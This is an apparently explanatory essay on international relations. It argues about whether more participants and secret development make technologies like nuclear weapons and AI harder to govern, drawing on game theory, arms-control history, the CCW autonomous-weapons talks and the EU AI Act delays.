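# Why more participants and secret development make emerging technologies harder to govern

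## The two claims and the ideas behind them

Technology governance means making and upholding rules about how people develop and use a technology. The rules can be national laws, treaties, industry standards or informal understandings about what to build and what not to build. Emerging technologies, whose capabilities and uses are still changing fast, are hard to govern partly because nobody yet knows what they will do. Some of the difficulty also comes from the actors involved, which are the states, firms and other bodies that can develop the technology or block a rule about it.

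Two claims about those actors come up repeatedly, for nuclear weapons in the last century and for artificial intelligence (AI) in this one. The participation claim is that a technology becomes harder to regulate as more actors gain a stake in it. The secrecy claim is that states speed up their own work when they fear that rivals are developing the technology in secret. Each combines several smaller claims, and a reader can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion.

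### The premises

The participation claim runs roughly as follows.

1. As a technology matures, more actors gain a stake in it.
2. A rule works only if most of those actors accept it, or if some authority can make them obey.
3. Each additional actor makes acceptable terms harder to find, and makes breaches harder to detect and answer.
4. Rules therefore arrive later, demand less or break down more often.

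The argument depends mostly on the idea that additional actors make terms harder to agree on and keep. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) makes this claim in general form about relations between states, and notes that students of games and of oligopoly had long thought the same. In a companion essay, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane list the number of players as one of three factors, along with how far the players' interests overlap and how much their future dealings matter to them. They add that perceptions are often decisive. So even if additional players do make agreement harder, it can still become easier as membership grows if something else improves enough.

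The secrecy claim has a longer chain.

1. A state suspects that a rival is developing the technology out of its sight.
2. It expects serious harm if the rival gets there first, and doubts that it could repair the harm afterwards.
3. It believes that faster work of its own would reduce the harm.
4. Neither a promise nor an inspection can settle the suspicion in time.
5. The state therefore speeds up, which may give the rival the same reasons to do so.

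Covert development means hiding work on a technology from rivals or inspectors, whether or not an agreement forbids the work. Examples include a company guarding its trade secrets and a government hiding a banned weapons plant. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement.

Even if the suspicion is mistaken, it can make a state hurry, but a state that expects to be able to catch up later has little reason to hurry even if the suspicion is correct. In the account given in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the American argument over the hydrogen bomb was about how much harm coming second would do. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

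### Three senses of participation

"More participation" can mean more developers, more parties to an agreement, or more groups with a say in a rule. These numbers can change independently. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while about 190 belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of which joined by promising never to develop such weapons. Having so many parties is meant to keep the number of developers small. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missile defences had only two parties, but the American side needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority of senators could have blocked it. A firm that publishes its designs may add developers within days without adding parties to any agreement.

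An increase in each number would also cause a different problem. More developers means more places to watch, more parties means more governments whose consent a negotiator needs, and more groups with a say means more chances for somebody to delay or veto a decision. Oye's version of the claim is narrower than the everyday one because it concerns the actors who must cooperate to achieve a common interest. He discusses splitting a large negotiation into bilateral or regional ones to reduce the number of these actors, though this also reduces the gains. On his version of the claim, one capable developer outside an agreement could matter more than a hundred minor ones.

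Modellers often make choices of this kind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat the pursuit of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains) as a contest between two states. They acknowledge that the world has more than two powers, but defend the choice on the grounds that so few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. Two may be a fair count of the leading developers, but it leaves open how many governments would have to sign a treaty, or how many groups inside each country could block one.

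### Promises that nobody can enforce

When two firms sign a contract, a court can make either of them pay for breaking it. No court has that power over states. International tribunals have no police of their own and depend on states to carry out their judgments. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common ruler rather than disorder.

Oye argues that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to a higher body. The mere possibility of a breach can prevent a deal that would leave everyone better off. Jervis adds that even sincere leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, since they may change their minds, new people take office, and new opportunities arise. Even a state that was certain of a rival's good faith today would therefore still have some reason for caution.

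An agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would respond. Many agreements meet this standard. Governments often commit to actions that benefit them all, partly because they expect to deal with one another again, although this expectation may encourage cooperation less among many parties than between two. Anarchy, the absence of an authority above states, is more or less constant, so it cannot by itself explain why states show restraint in some cases and race in others.

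The participation claim has to take a different form for domestic law than for treaties, because a legislature can compel firms that object, while a state can stay out of a treaty. An additional firm makes a national law harder to pass mainly because it can lobby, delay or litigate.

### The security dilemma

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In his account, groups that live alongside one another without a higher authority have to worry about attack, so they gather power to be safe. This makes their neighbours less safe, and the neighbours prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely secure, the cycle continues even if none of them wants conquest.

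Jervis similarly argued that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. The British navy is one of his examples. Britain wanted a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British believed it was meant for use against them. Jervis thought they were partly right, but that they often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

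Jervis then argued that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. One way to measure this is by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the amount is 50 cents and one state adds $100 million of arms, its neighbour can restore its own security with $50 million. If that alarms the first state, it needs only $25 million in reply, and the additions shrink until the combined total settles at $200 million. If the amount is $1.50, the additions run $100 million, $150 million, $225 million and keep growing. The dollar figures are invented, but the reasoning for the 50-cent case is Jervis's. A separate aspect of the balance is whether a state does better to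 strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has. This affects the risk of war in a crisis more than it affects the arms race.

The other variable is whether states can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. If they can, the neighbour can spend its $50 million on things that protect it but cannot be used to attack, such as fortifications. The original state then has no reason to respond, and the sequence ends after one exchange. Jervis thought this variable was the more powerful one because a defensive advantage only eases the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between the two kinds of capability nearly eliminates it. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

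| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive capabilities look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma operates, but states can often find compatible policies |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

Jervis placed most periods of history in the top right of his table. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, largely because its leaders believed that offence had a big advantage. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage.

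### Why dual use makes the dilemma worse

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, so the same equipment, materials and skills can serve either. The distinction between civilian and military uses differs from the one between defence and offence, but when either is blurred, outsiders find it harder to work out what a state intends from what it builds.

Jervis lists three benefits for states when offensive and defensive capabilities differ. Peaceful states can recognise each other. States get warning of aggression, because offensive weapons usually take time to procure and are hard to disguise. They also have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on the weapons that are useful for attack. Dual use weakens all three benefits. Jervis notes, for instance, that a transport link alarms a state's neighbours more if it has no commercial value, since only a military purpose can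 then explain it. A dual-use technology nearly always has commercial value, so a government with a weapons programme has a ready excuse, and others cannot prove their innocence by pointing to civilian uses. Negotiators who want a ban must either give up some of those uses or find a way to police the boundary between civilian and military use.

AI is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

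Dual use is a matter of degree, and some equipment will be much easier to classify than the rest. A similar problem came up at the disarmament conferences between the world wars, where several statesmen insisted that every weapon was offensive or defensive depending on who held it. John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that there could still be clear cases on either side without a precise line between them. Most of the delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker.

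### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help distinguish fear from ambition. In the tables below, each of two states chooses either to restrain itself or to race. The state's own payoff comes first and its rival's second, and higher is better. The order of preferences follows Oye and Jervis, but the numbers are only illustrative.

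The prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game, which Jervis and Oye call the Stag Hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
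| **State races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only difference between the two games is that 3 and 4 are swapped. Each state's first choice is to race alone in the prisoner's dilemma but mutual restraint in the assurance game.

Take the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival restrains itself, racing brings 4 and restraint 3. If the rival races, racing brings 2 and restraint nothing. Racing is better by 1 in one case and by 2 in the other, so in a single round no belief about the rival can change the choice. A state with perfect inspectors, who could assure it that the rival had no programme at all, would race anyway. Both states end up with 2 when they could have had 3, and fear is not needed to explain it. (Fear might still affect how hard a state races, since racing is worth more to it when the rival races too. A table with only two choices cannot show this.)

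In the assurance game, a state gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing if its rival restrains itself, but 0 from restraint and 2 from racing if its rival races. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do, and it will race if its confidence in the rival falls below some level. Two governments might both prefer mutual restraint until one hears a rumour of a hidden laboratory. If that government believes the rumour, its best choice changes from restraint to racing, even though its aims and payoffs are the same. Suspicion can also spread. Jervis observes that when one hunter voices a doubt about the others, they have more reason to expect him to defect, and so more reason to defect themselves. Each additional hunter is another person to doubt, which is one way the participation claim connects to the secrecy claim.

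A race between two mutually suspicious states is therefore weak evidence for the secrecy claim, because they might have raced even if each could see what the other was doing. Oye relays a related warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should first consider Deadlock, a game in which at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so no bargain was ever available. In another game, Chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides. A state that expects its rival to race does better to hold back, so fear of the rival racing discourages it from racing.

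The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether a player prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and officials do not always make that comparison. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would roughly cancel, and Britain would have wasted its money but be otherwise no worse off. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, to Britain's advantage. He never mentioned that both sides might choose not to build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Because of this omission, we also cannot tell which of the two games he thought Britain was in. The railway was also a dual-use technology,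 since Nicholson thought it would help Britain defend and Russia attack.

People now disagree about the same comparison for superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium, as Roussel and colleagues describe them, hold that a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the dangers of the race make it an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues get both results from one model. When states rate the harm from losing control of the AI below their fear of a rival's lead, a race is the only stable outcome, and this happens most readily when the two are about level. If they rate that harm higher, there is a range where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and if they rate it very high, both states pause.

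The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The boundaries in the model also depend on assumed values, including a 15% risk of catastrophe when a state races. The more general point does not depend on those values. A change in how governments rate the outcomes can move them from one game to the other, even if nobody has started or stopped hiding anything.

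## Why more parties make an agreement harder to reach

Both of those games begin after the bargaining is over, when the two states already know what restraint would mean and need no one else's consent. Real negotiators have to settle the terms first, often with several other governments. Extra parties could make this harder for four reasons. Talks require more resources, more governments can refuse, their interests are likely to differ more, and, if the talks drag on, more people come to depend on the technology.

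### Bargaining costs

A group of n governments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two governments form one pair, five form ten, 30 form 435, and 128 form 8,128. If every pair had to negotiate separately, the time and effort required would grow roughly with the square of the number of governments. In practice, a chair can circulate one draft for everyone to comment on, and governments with similar views can share a spokesman, so the growth is probably closer to proportional.

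Some difficulties remain even with a good chair. Every delegation needs instructions from its government, and a change of wording may mean they all have to ask for new ones. Each government also has a reason to hide the least it would accept, so the others have to work it out by making offers.

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, give some idea of how long negotiations can take. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists expert group meetings totaling 62 days between 2017 and 2023. The group took ten days in 2018 to affirm ten guiding principles and seven days in 2019 to identify an eleventh. It met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any other year on the list,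 but adopted no substantive report.

Sixty-two days in seven years is little time to spend on talks if the alternative is an arms race. Bargaining for that long can delay an agreement, but it seems unlikely to prevent one that the parties badly want. The number of days also doesn't explain why the talks were slow, because a government that dislikes the likely result can waste time on purpose. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

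### Vetoes

Any state can refuse to sign a treaty, but its refusal does not by itself stop the others from signing. The refusal amounts to a veto when the forum requires consensus, as the CCW does, or when the other states see no point in a treaty without that state.

Suppose each party would accept a particular text with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all n parties accept is 0.95^n. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for parties that are nearly certain to accept.

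| Number of parties | Chance that all accept, at 0.95 each | Chance that all accept, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.28 |

Governments do not decide independently. Allies follow one another, small states often follow a regional leader, and all see much of the same evidence. If the 30 parties consisted of three blocs of ten, and each bloc always decided as one, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.86. If all 30 decided as one, it would be 0.95. Governments' decisions are usually correlated to some extent, so a calculation that assumes independence normally makes agreement look harder than it is.

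Treating the parties' decisions as independent can also overstate the chance of agreement when a term that pleases one party offends another. If there are 20 possible texts and each of 20 rivals objects to a different one, every text has an objector and no agreement is possible. Yet each rival accepts 95% of the texts, and multiplying those 20 probabilities gives a 36% chance of success.

The calculation also wrongly treats the text as fixed, when a chair can soften the wording until the objectors give way. On the 0.95 assumption, the odds of consensus among 128 parties are about 1 in 700. Yet the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded in a United Nations transcript, and the review conference also reached consensus in November. Large groups can agree, but the content of the agreement usually suffers.

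The calculation also assumes that every party is equally likely to accept. If 127 parties are certain to accept and one has only a 10% chance of accepting, the chance of agreement is 10%. Removing 100 of the willing parties would not change that.

### Differing interests

It therefore matters who the additional parties are. Take a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, where 0 means no rule, which is also what everyone gets if the talks fail. Each government has a favourite point on the scale and will accept any rule that is at least as close to its favourite as 0 is. A government whose favourite is 4 will accept anything up to 8. (The numbers are invented.)

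Three governments with favourites at 4, 6 and 8 can agree on a rule as strict as 8. If a fourth joins with a favourite at 5 or 7, the limit stays at 8, because the newcomer would accept any rule that the government at 4 would accept. If the fourth government's favourite is 1, the strictest rule that all four will accept drops to 2.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that adding a veto holder makes no difference if the newcomer's preferences lie within the range that existing veto holders already cover. He calls this absorption. On this view, numbers make agreement harder only indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with unusual preferences. The effect should be large when governments join more or less at random, and small when the most reluctant government took part from the start.

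### Breadth and depth

The same example shows why negotiators might have to choose between breadth, the number of parties, and depth, how much the agreement changes what those parties would otherwise do. Three governments that each make 8 units of change produce a total of 24. If they admit the reluctant fourth, all four must settle for 2 units each, and the total drops to 8.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom modelled this trade-off in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), assuming that states want different levels of cooperation but a single policy applies to every member. They found that a body can end up with deeper cooperation if it starts with the most enthusiastic states and admits the others gradually than if it admits everyone at the outset. Latecomers have to accept the existing level of cooperation, and the enthusiasts are already members and can defend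 it. The European Community developed in roughly this way, beginning with six members and requiring later entrants to accept its accumulated body of law.

Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off depends on requiring every party to adopt the same policy. If an agreement can set a different level for each party, a reluctant state can join on modest terms without lowering the others' commitments. In the example, three governments would stay at 8 and the fourth would promise 2, raising the total from 24 to 26 units.

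Letting parties accept different terms helps more when they want to reduce a common harm such as pollution, because a small contribution from a reluctant state is better than none. Rivals who are limiting weapons may care more about their position relative to one another, and a government might refuse stricter limits than its rival accepts. Different terms can also be hard to justify. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of its parties keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and many of the others have complained about this for decades.

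Starting with enthusiastic governments has a drawback when only a few states can build the technology. These governments may agree quickly on a strict rule, but it will have little direct effect if none of them was going to build the technology anyway. The 24 units in the example would then overstate the agreement's depth, which depends on what the parties would have done without it.

### Stakes that build up

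While the parties wait for reluctant governments to agree, the technology spreads. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, it is still easy to change, but people do not know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they understand the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

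The later difficulty comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which people adapt other things to a technology until they can no longer remove it without disturbing those things too. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which raised the fuel's octane rating. Manufacturers designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refineries invested in producing it. A ban in the 1920s would mainly have affected a few companies. Fifty years later, a ban also affected carmakers, oil companies and drivers, who all had reasons to ask for delay. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct once they found a mistake.

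Entrenchment concerns groups with a say in a rule more than parties to a treaty, and it implies that the number of these groups is only a rough guide to how much they will resist. A million casual users may resist less than one industry that has rebuilt its factories around the technology. Support for regulation can also grow as a technology spreads, because more people are harmed by it and harms that nobody could prove at first become easier to document.

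The European Union has postponed parts of its own AI Act, which became law in August 2024. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Comparable duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due a year later. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

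Many of those who asked for a delay were the users and producers Collingridge would have expected. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The signatories included the AI developer Mistral, but also Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, whose main business is not selling AI. More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions later opposed the changes. The amending law also roughly fits the theory. It postponed duties that would have fallen on many ordinary businesses, but added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, which few respectable companies would want to defend.

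Other evidence suggests that accumulated stakes were only part of the cause. Companies were not the only ones asking. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, and Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, did so in September. Draghi wanted to wait until the drawbacks of the high-risk rules were better understood, which is closer to the early half of Collingridge's dilemma than to the late half. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and this was true. (The committees writing those standards include many company employees and work by consensus, so the lateness may owe something to bargaining costs and to business interests too.)

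Businesses had also opposed the Act before. More than 150 executives signed an open letter against the draft in June 2023, and the EU passed it anyway. The 2025 letter had far fewer signatures, but the EU later postponed most of what it asked to have postponed. Between the two letters, European governments had become more worried about falling behind American and Chinese companies, and the deadline had come much closer. The case supports the idea that people with investments in a technology ask for delay, but it gives little reason to think their number determines whether they get it.

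### Two negotiations compared

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the CCW talks on autonomous weapons seem to be a simple example of how more parties make agreement harder. Five governments agreed to limit the most powerful weapons of their day in under three months, while the 128 governments in the CCW talks have not agreed on any binding limits after more than a decade.

The Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921, when the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), some still under construction. The treaty of 6 February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties were rivals who cared a great deal about relative strength, and their commitments differed in the way Gilligan later described.

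Small numbers did help. The three largest naval powers settled most of the capital-ship terms among themselves before bringing in the other two. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications at various Pacific bases. This trade would have been harder if dozens of other governments had also wanted concessions in return for signing. It also helped the American side that its codebreakers were reading the telegrams telling Japan's delegates how much they could concede. Because the Senate could block the treaty, Hughes put a leading senator from each party on his delegation, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 1.

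But the three largest powers also wanted to save money. Britain had war debts, Congress was reluctant to pay for the American building programme, and Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget. Their interests diverged more on smaller vessels, and five governments were too many to agree on total limits. France would not accept a low ceiling on submarines, and the treaty set no total for submarines or cruisers.

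Later naval talks show that the outcome can change even when the number of parties does not. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers and other smaller ships. France and Italy stayed out of the negotiations, so there were fewer parties than at the Washington conference, but the talks still collapsed, mainly because the Americans and the British disagreed about cruisers. The same three powers agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930. By then the American and British governments had changed, and so had the terms the three powers were willing to accept.

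The autonomous weapons talks differ from the Washington conference in their rules as well as their size. A single objection can block a decision in the CCW, while the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* says the consensus rule was clearly important to member states when they took the subject to the CCW. Some of the difficulty attributed to the number of parties may therefore come from governments that chose a forum where they could block a rule they disliked.

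A large majority of countries wanted a stronger outcome than they got. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes a Red Cross statement that 163 states had called, through a General Assembly committee resolution, for an instrument to be negotiated. Both totals include countries outside the CCW. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries at the review conference supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

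Seven countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations, and the United States and Russia were expected to oppose them. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported their opposition in September, as the expert group's final session ended, and The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported it again on the morning the conference opened. On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

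*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks in detail. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By his account, supporters of a treaty first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, they then accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At first the instrument was presumed to become a protocol, but that presumption was later dropped. By about 2 a.m. the draft no longer settled whether the result would bind anyone, though it still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

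The talks over this one paragraph show the trade-off between breadth and depth. Nobody used a veto to end them, but to keep everyone's support, the majority gave up the parts that would have required anyone to change anything.

The final text added little to earlier mandates. In 2021 the parties told the expert group to elaborate possible measures, and the group's next mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument. The new mandate is to elaborate an instrument within two years. That is some progress, and the conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. The group may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews notes. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

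### Numbers or interests

Imagining the Geneva talks with fewer parties helps separate the two explanations. If only the leading military powers had attended, the United States and Russia would still have been in the room, but most of the hundred or so countries that wanted a treaty would not. The talks would have been easier to conduct, but there is no obvious reason to expect a stronger text. In Tsebelis's terms, the parties left out hardly extended the range of preferences on the reluctant side.

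Russia was also reluctant from the beginning. After the first meeting in 2014, CCW members discussed whether to continue the talks. Most of the twenty who spoke on this wanted to carry on, but Russia doubted whether the talks should continue at all, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. This was long before drones with some autonomy became common on the battlefield. Russia may have hardened its position since then because it has more at stake, but its reluctance came first. In the same period, countries on the other side went from asking for more informal meetings to demanding a binding treaty, partly because of how drones were being used in Ukraine and Sudan.

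The CCW's history supports this. Its members adopted a binding ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995 and binding rules on unexploded munitions in 2003, both by consensus. The convention had fewer parties then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still had dozens, and no great power was determined to stop either protocol.

The two cases also differ in ways that have little to do with the number of parties or their attitudes. A battleship took years to build and cost a lot of money, and anybody could see it and estimate its tonnage. Autonomy depends partly on software, and the parties have spent years arguing about what the term covers. Many autonomous weapons are also cheap. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could buy or build some of them. A deal among five governments would leave out far more potential developers today than it did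 in 1922, when very few countries could build a modern battleship.

The great powers' interests explain most of the contrast between Washington and Geneva, and the number of parties explains some of the rest. Having more parties slowed the talks and made trades like the Pacific one harder to arrange. Under a consensus rule, broad membership also gave the reluctant powers partners who were anxious to keep them in the agreement and kept making concessions.

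The majority could get around the formal veto in Geneva in two ways. According to Stop Killer Robots, the consent of 65 parties is enough to convene a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the CCW, and 66 have already said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. That effort produced a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. With either route, the majority would still have to decide how much a treaty on autonomous weapons is worth without the countries that are building many of them.

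## Why more parties make an agreement harder to keep

After an agreement takes effect, each party must repeatedly decide whether to keep it. Suppose for now that every party can see exactly what the others are doing, which rules out hidden violations and false alarms. The agreement can still break down because some parties gain by leaving it or because nobody wants to punish those that do.

### Small shares of a common benefit

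In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Anyone who contributes to a common benefit bears the whole burden of the contribution but receives only part of the benefit, and that part is usually smaller in a larger group. Each member is therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing.

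Suppose that a party gives up 2 units of benefit by showing restraint, and that its restraint creates 3 units, which all n parties share equally. If everyone shows restraint, each party receives 3 units and gives up 2, for a net gain of 1. But each party gets back only 3/n units from its own restraint. With two parties, it gets back 1.5 units and has a net loss of 0.5, and with ten, it gets back 0.3 and has a net loss of 1.7. Any group of two or more faces a prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation to race is stronger in a larger group.

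Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough to act alone. If one of the ten parties received 80% of the benefit, it would gain 2.4 from its own restraint and give up 2, so it would hold back whatever the others did. Ten parties with very unequal stakes might therefore manage more restraint than five with equal stakes.

Olson's logic predicts the least cooperation when the parties meet only once, but governments deal with one another for decades and can answer a breach later. Oye explains that this works well between two parties because retaliation harms only the one that broke the agreement. He then imagines a prisoner's dilemma with 20 prisoners instead of 2. A confession by any one of them could convict all the rest, so a prisoner who answers one confession with another also harms the 18 who kept quiet. They may retaliate in turn, spreading the behaviour the punishment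 was meant to stop. Oye's historical example is the alliance system of 1914, in which retaliation against one member amounted to retaliation against all.

In the companion essay, Axelrod and Keohane separate three requirements for punishment. The parties must be able to identify the offender, direct the punishment at it, and have enough reason to carry it out. Even if all conduct is visible, only the first is certain. The third raises another free-rider problem, since everyone who keeps a rule benefits when somebody enforces it, but each would rather leave the work to someone else. When Britain devalued the pound in 1931, many countries suffered, but no government had enough reason to spend resources on changing British policy.

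### How patient the parties have to be

The simplest threat is that everyone will abandon the agreement for good if anyone breaks it, with no attempt to single out the offender. Whether this deters a party depends on how much that party cares about the future, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.5, a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.5 now, and the same gain a round later is worth 0.25.

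Let C be a party's payoff in each round while everyone keeps the agreement, D its payoff in the round when it alone breaks it, and P its payoff in each round after the collapse. Keeping the agreement forever is worth C/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

In the example, C is 1 and P is 0. A party that breaks the agreement still receives 3/n from each of the other n − 1 parties, so D is 3 − 3/n. With two parties D is 1.5, and δ must be at least 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. With ten parties D is 2.7, and δ must be at least 1.7/2.7, or 0.63.

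Suppose instead that each party's restraint is worth 1.5 to every party, including itself, however many parties there are. The two-party case stays the same. For n parties, C is 1.5n − 2 and D is 1.5(n − 1), so the requirement becomes 1/(3(n − 1)).

| Number of parties | Lowest δ if the parties share a benefit of 3 | Lowest δ if each party receives 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
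| 10 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

When the parties share a benefit of 3, the temptation to cheat rises from 0.5 to 1.7 as the group grows from two to ten, but each party's loss from a collapse stays at 1 per round. When each party receives 1.5 however many parties there are, the temptation stays at 0.5 while the loss grows from 1 to 13 per round. The number of parties can also make no difference. FAO's *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a United Nations report on environmental treaties, works through a case in which the cost of restraint rises steeply with the amount, and δ must be at least one half for any number of countries.

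This part of the participation claim fits technologies where one party's restraint benefits each of the others less as their number grows. Armies are a fair example. A country that disbands a tank division makes its neighbours safer, but the division could have attacked only one of them at a time. Research that makes viruses more transmissible is closer to the opposite case, where the benefit to each party doesn't shrink. A laboratory that refrains from it spares every country some risk of a pandemic, and one country's gain in safety doesn't reduce another's. Nuclear weapons share features of both cases, since a warhead aimed at one country cannot also hit another, but a large nuclear war would harm nearly everyone.

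Even the highest δ in the table, 0.63, is not very demanding if a round lasts a year, since it lets a government discount the future by almost 60% a year. But a round lasts as long as the others need to respond, and if a breach can bring a decisive lead before they do, there may be no later round in which to punish it. Every party also has to meet the requirement. Oye points out that a larger group is more likely to include a government that discounts the future heavily, or one too weak at home to carry out a policy of responding in kind. A regime that expects a coup within months may care little about next year's payoffs, and if the agreement relies on a threat of permanent retaliation, a breach by one such regime is enough to end it for everyone.

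### Threats that nobody would carry out

The parties also have little reason to believe a threat of permanent retaliation. They can foresee that, after a breach, they would all be better off if they forgave the offender and started again.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asked how many parties can keep an agreement if they are always free to renegotiate it. The punishment he proposed is milder than permanent collapse: after one round of cheating, the offender must show restraint for a round while the others race, and then everyone returns to the agreement. The other parties must prefer this punishment to forgiving the offender at once.

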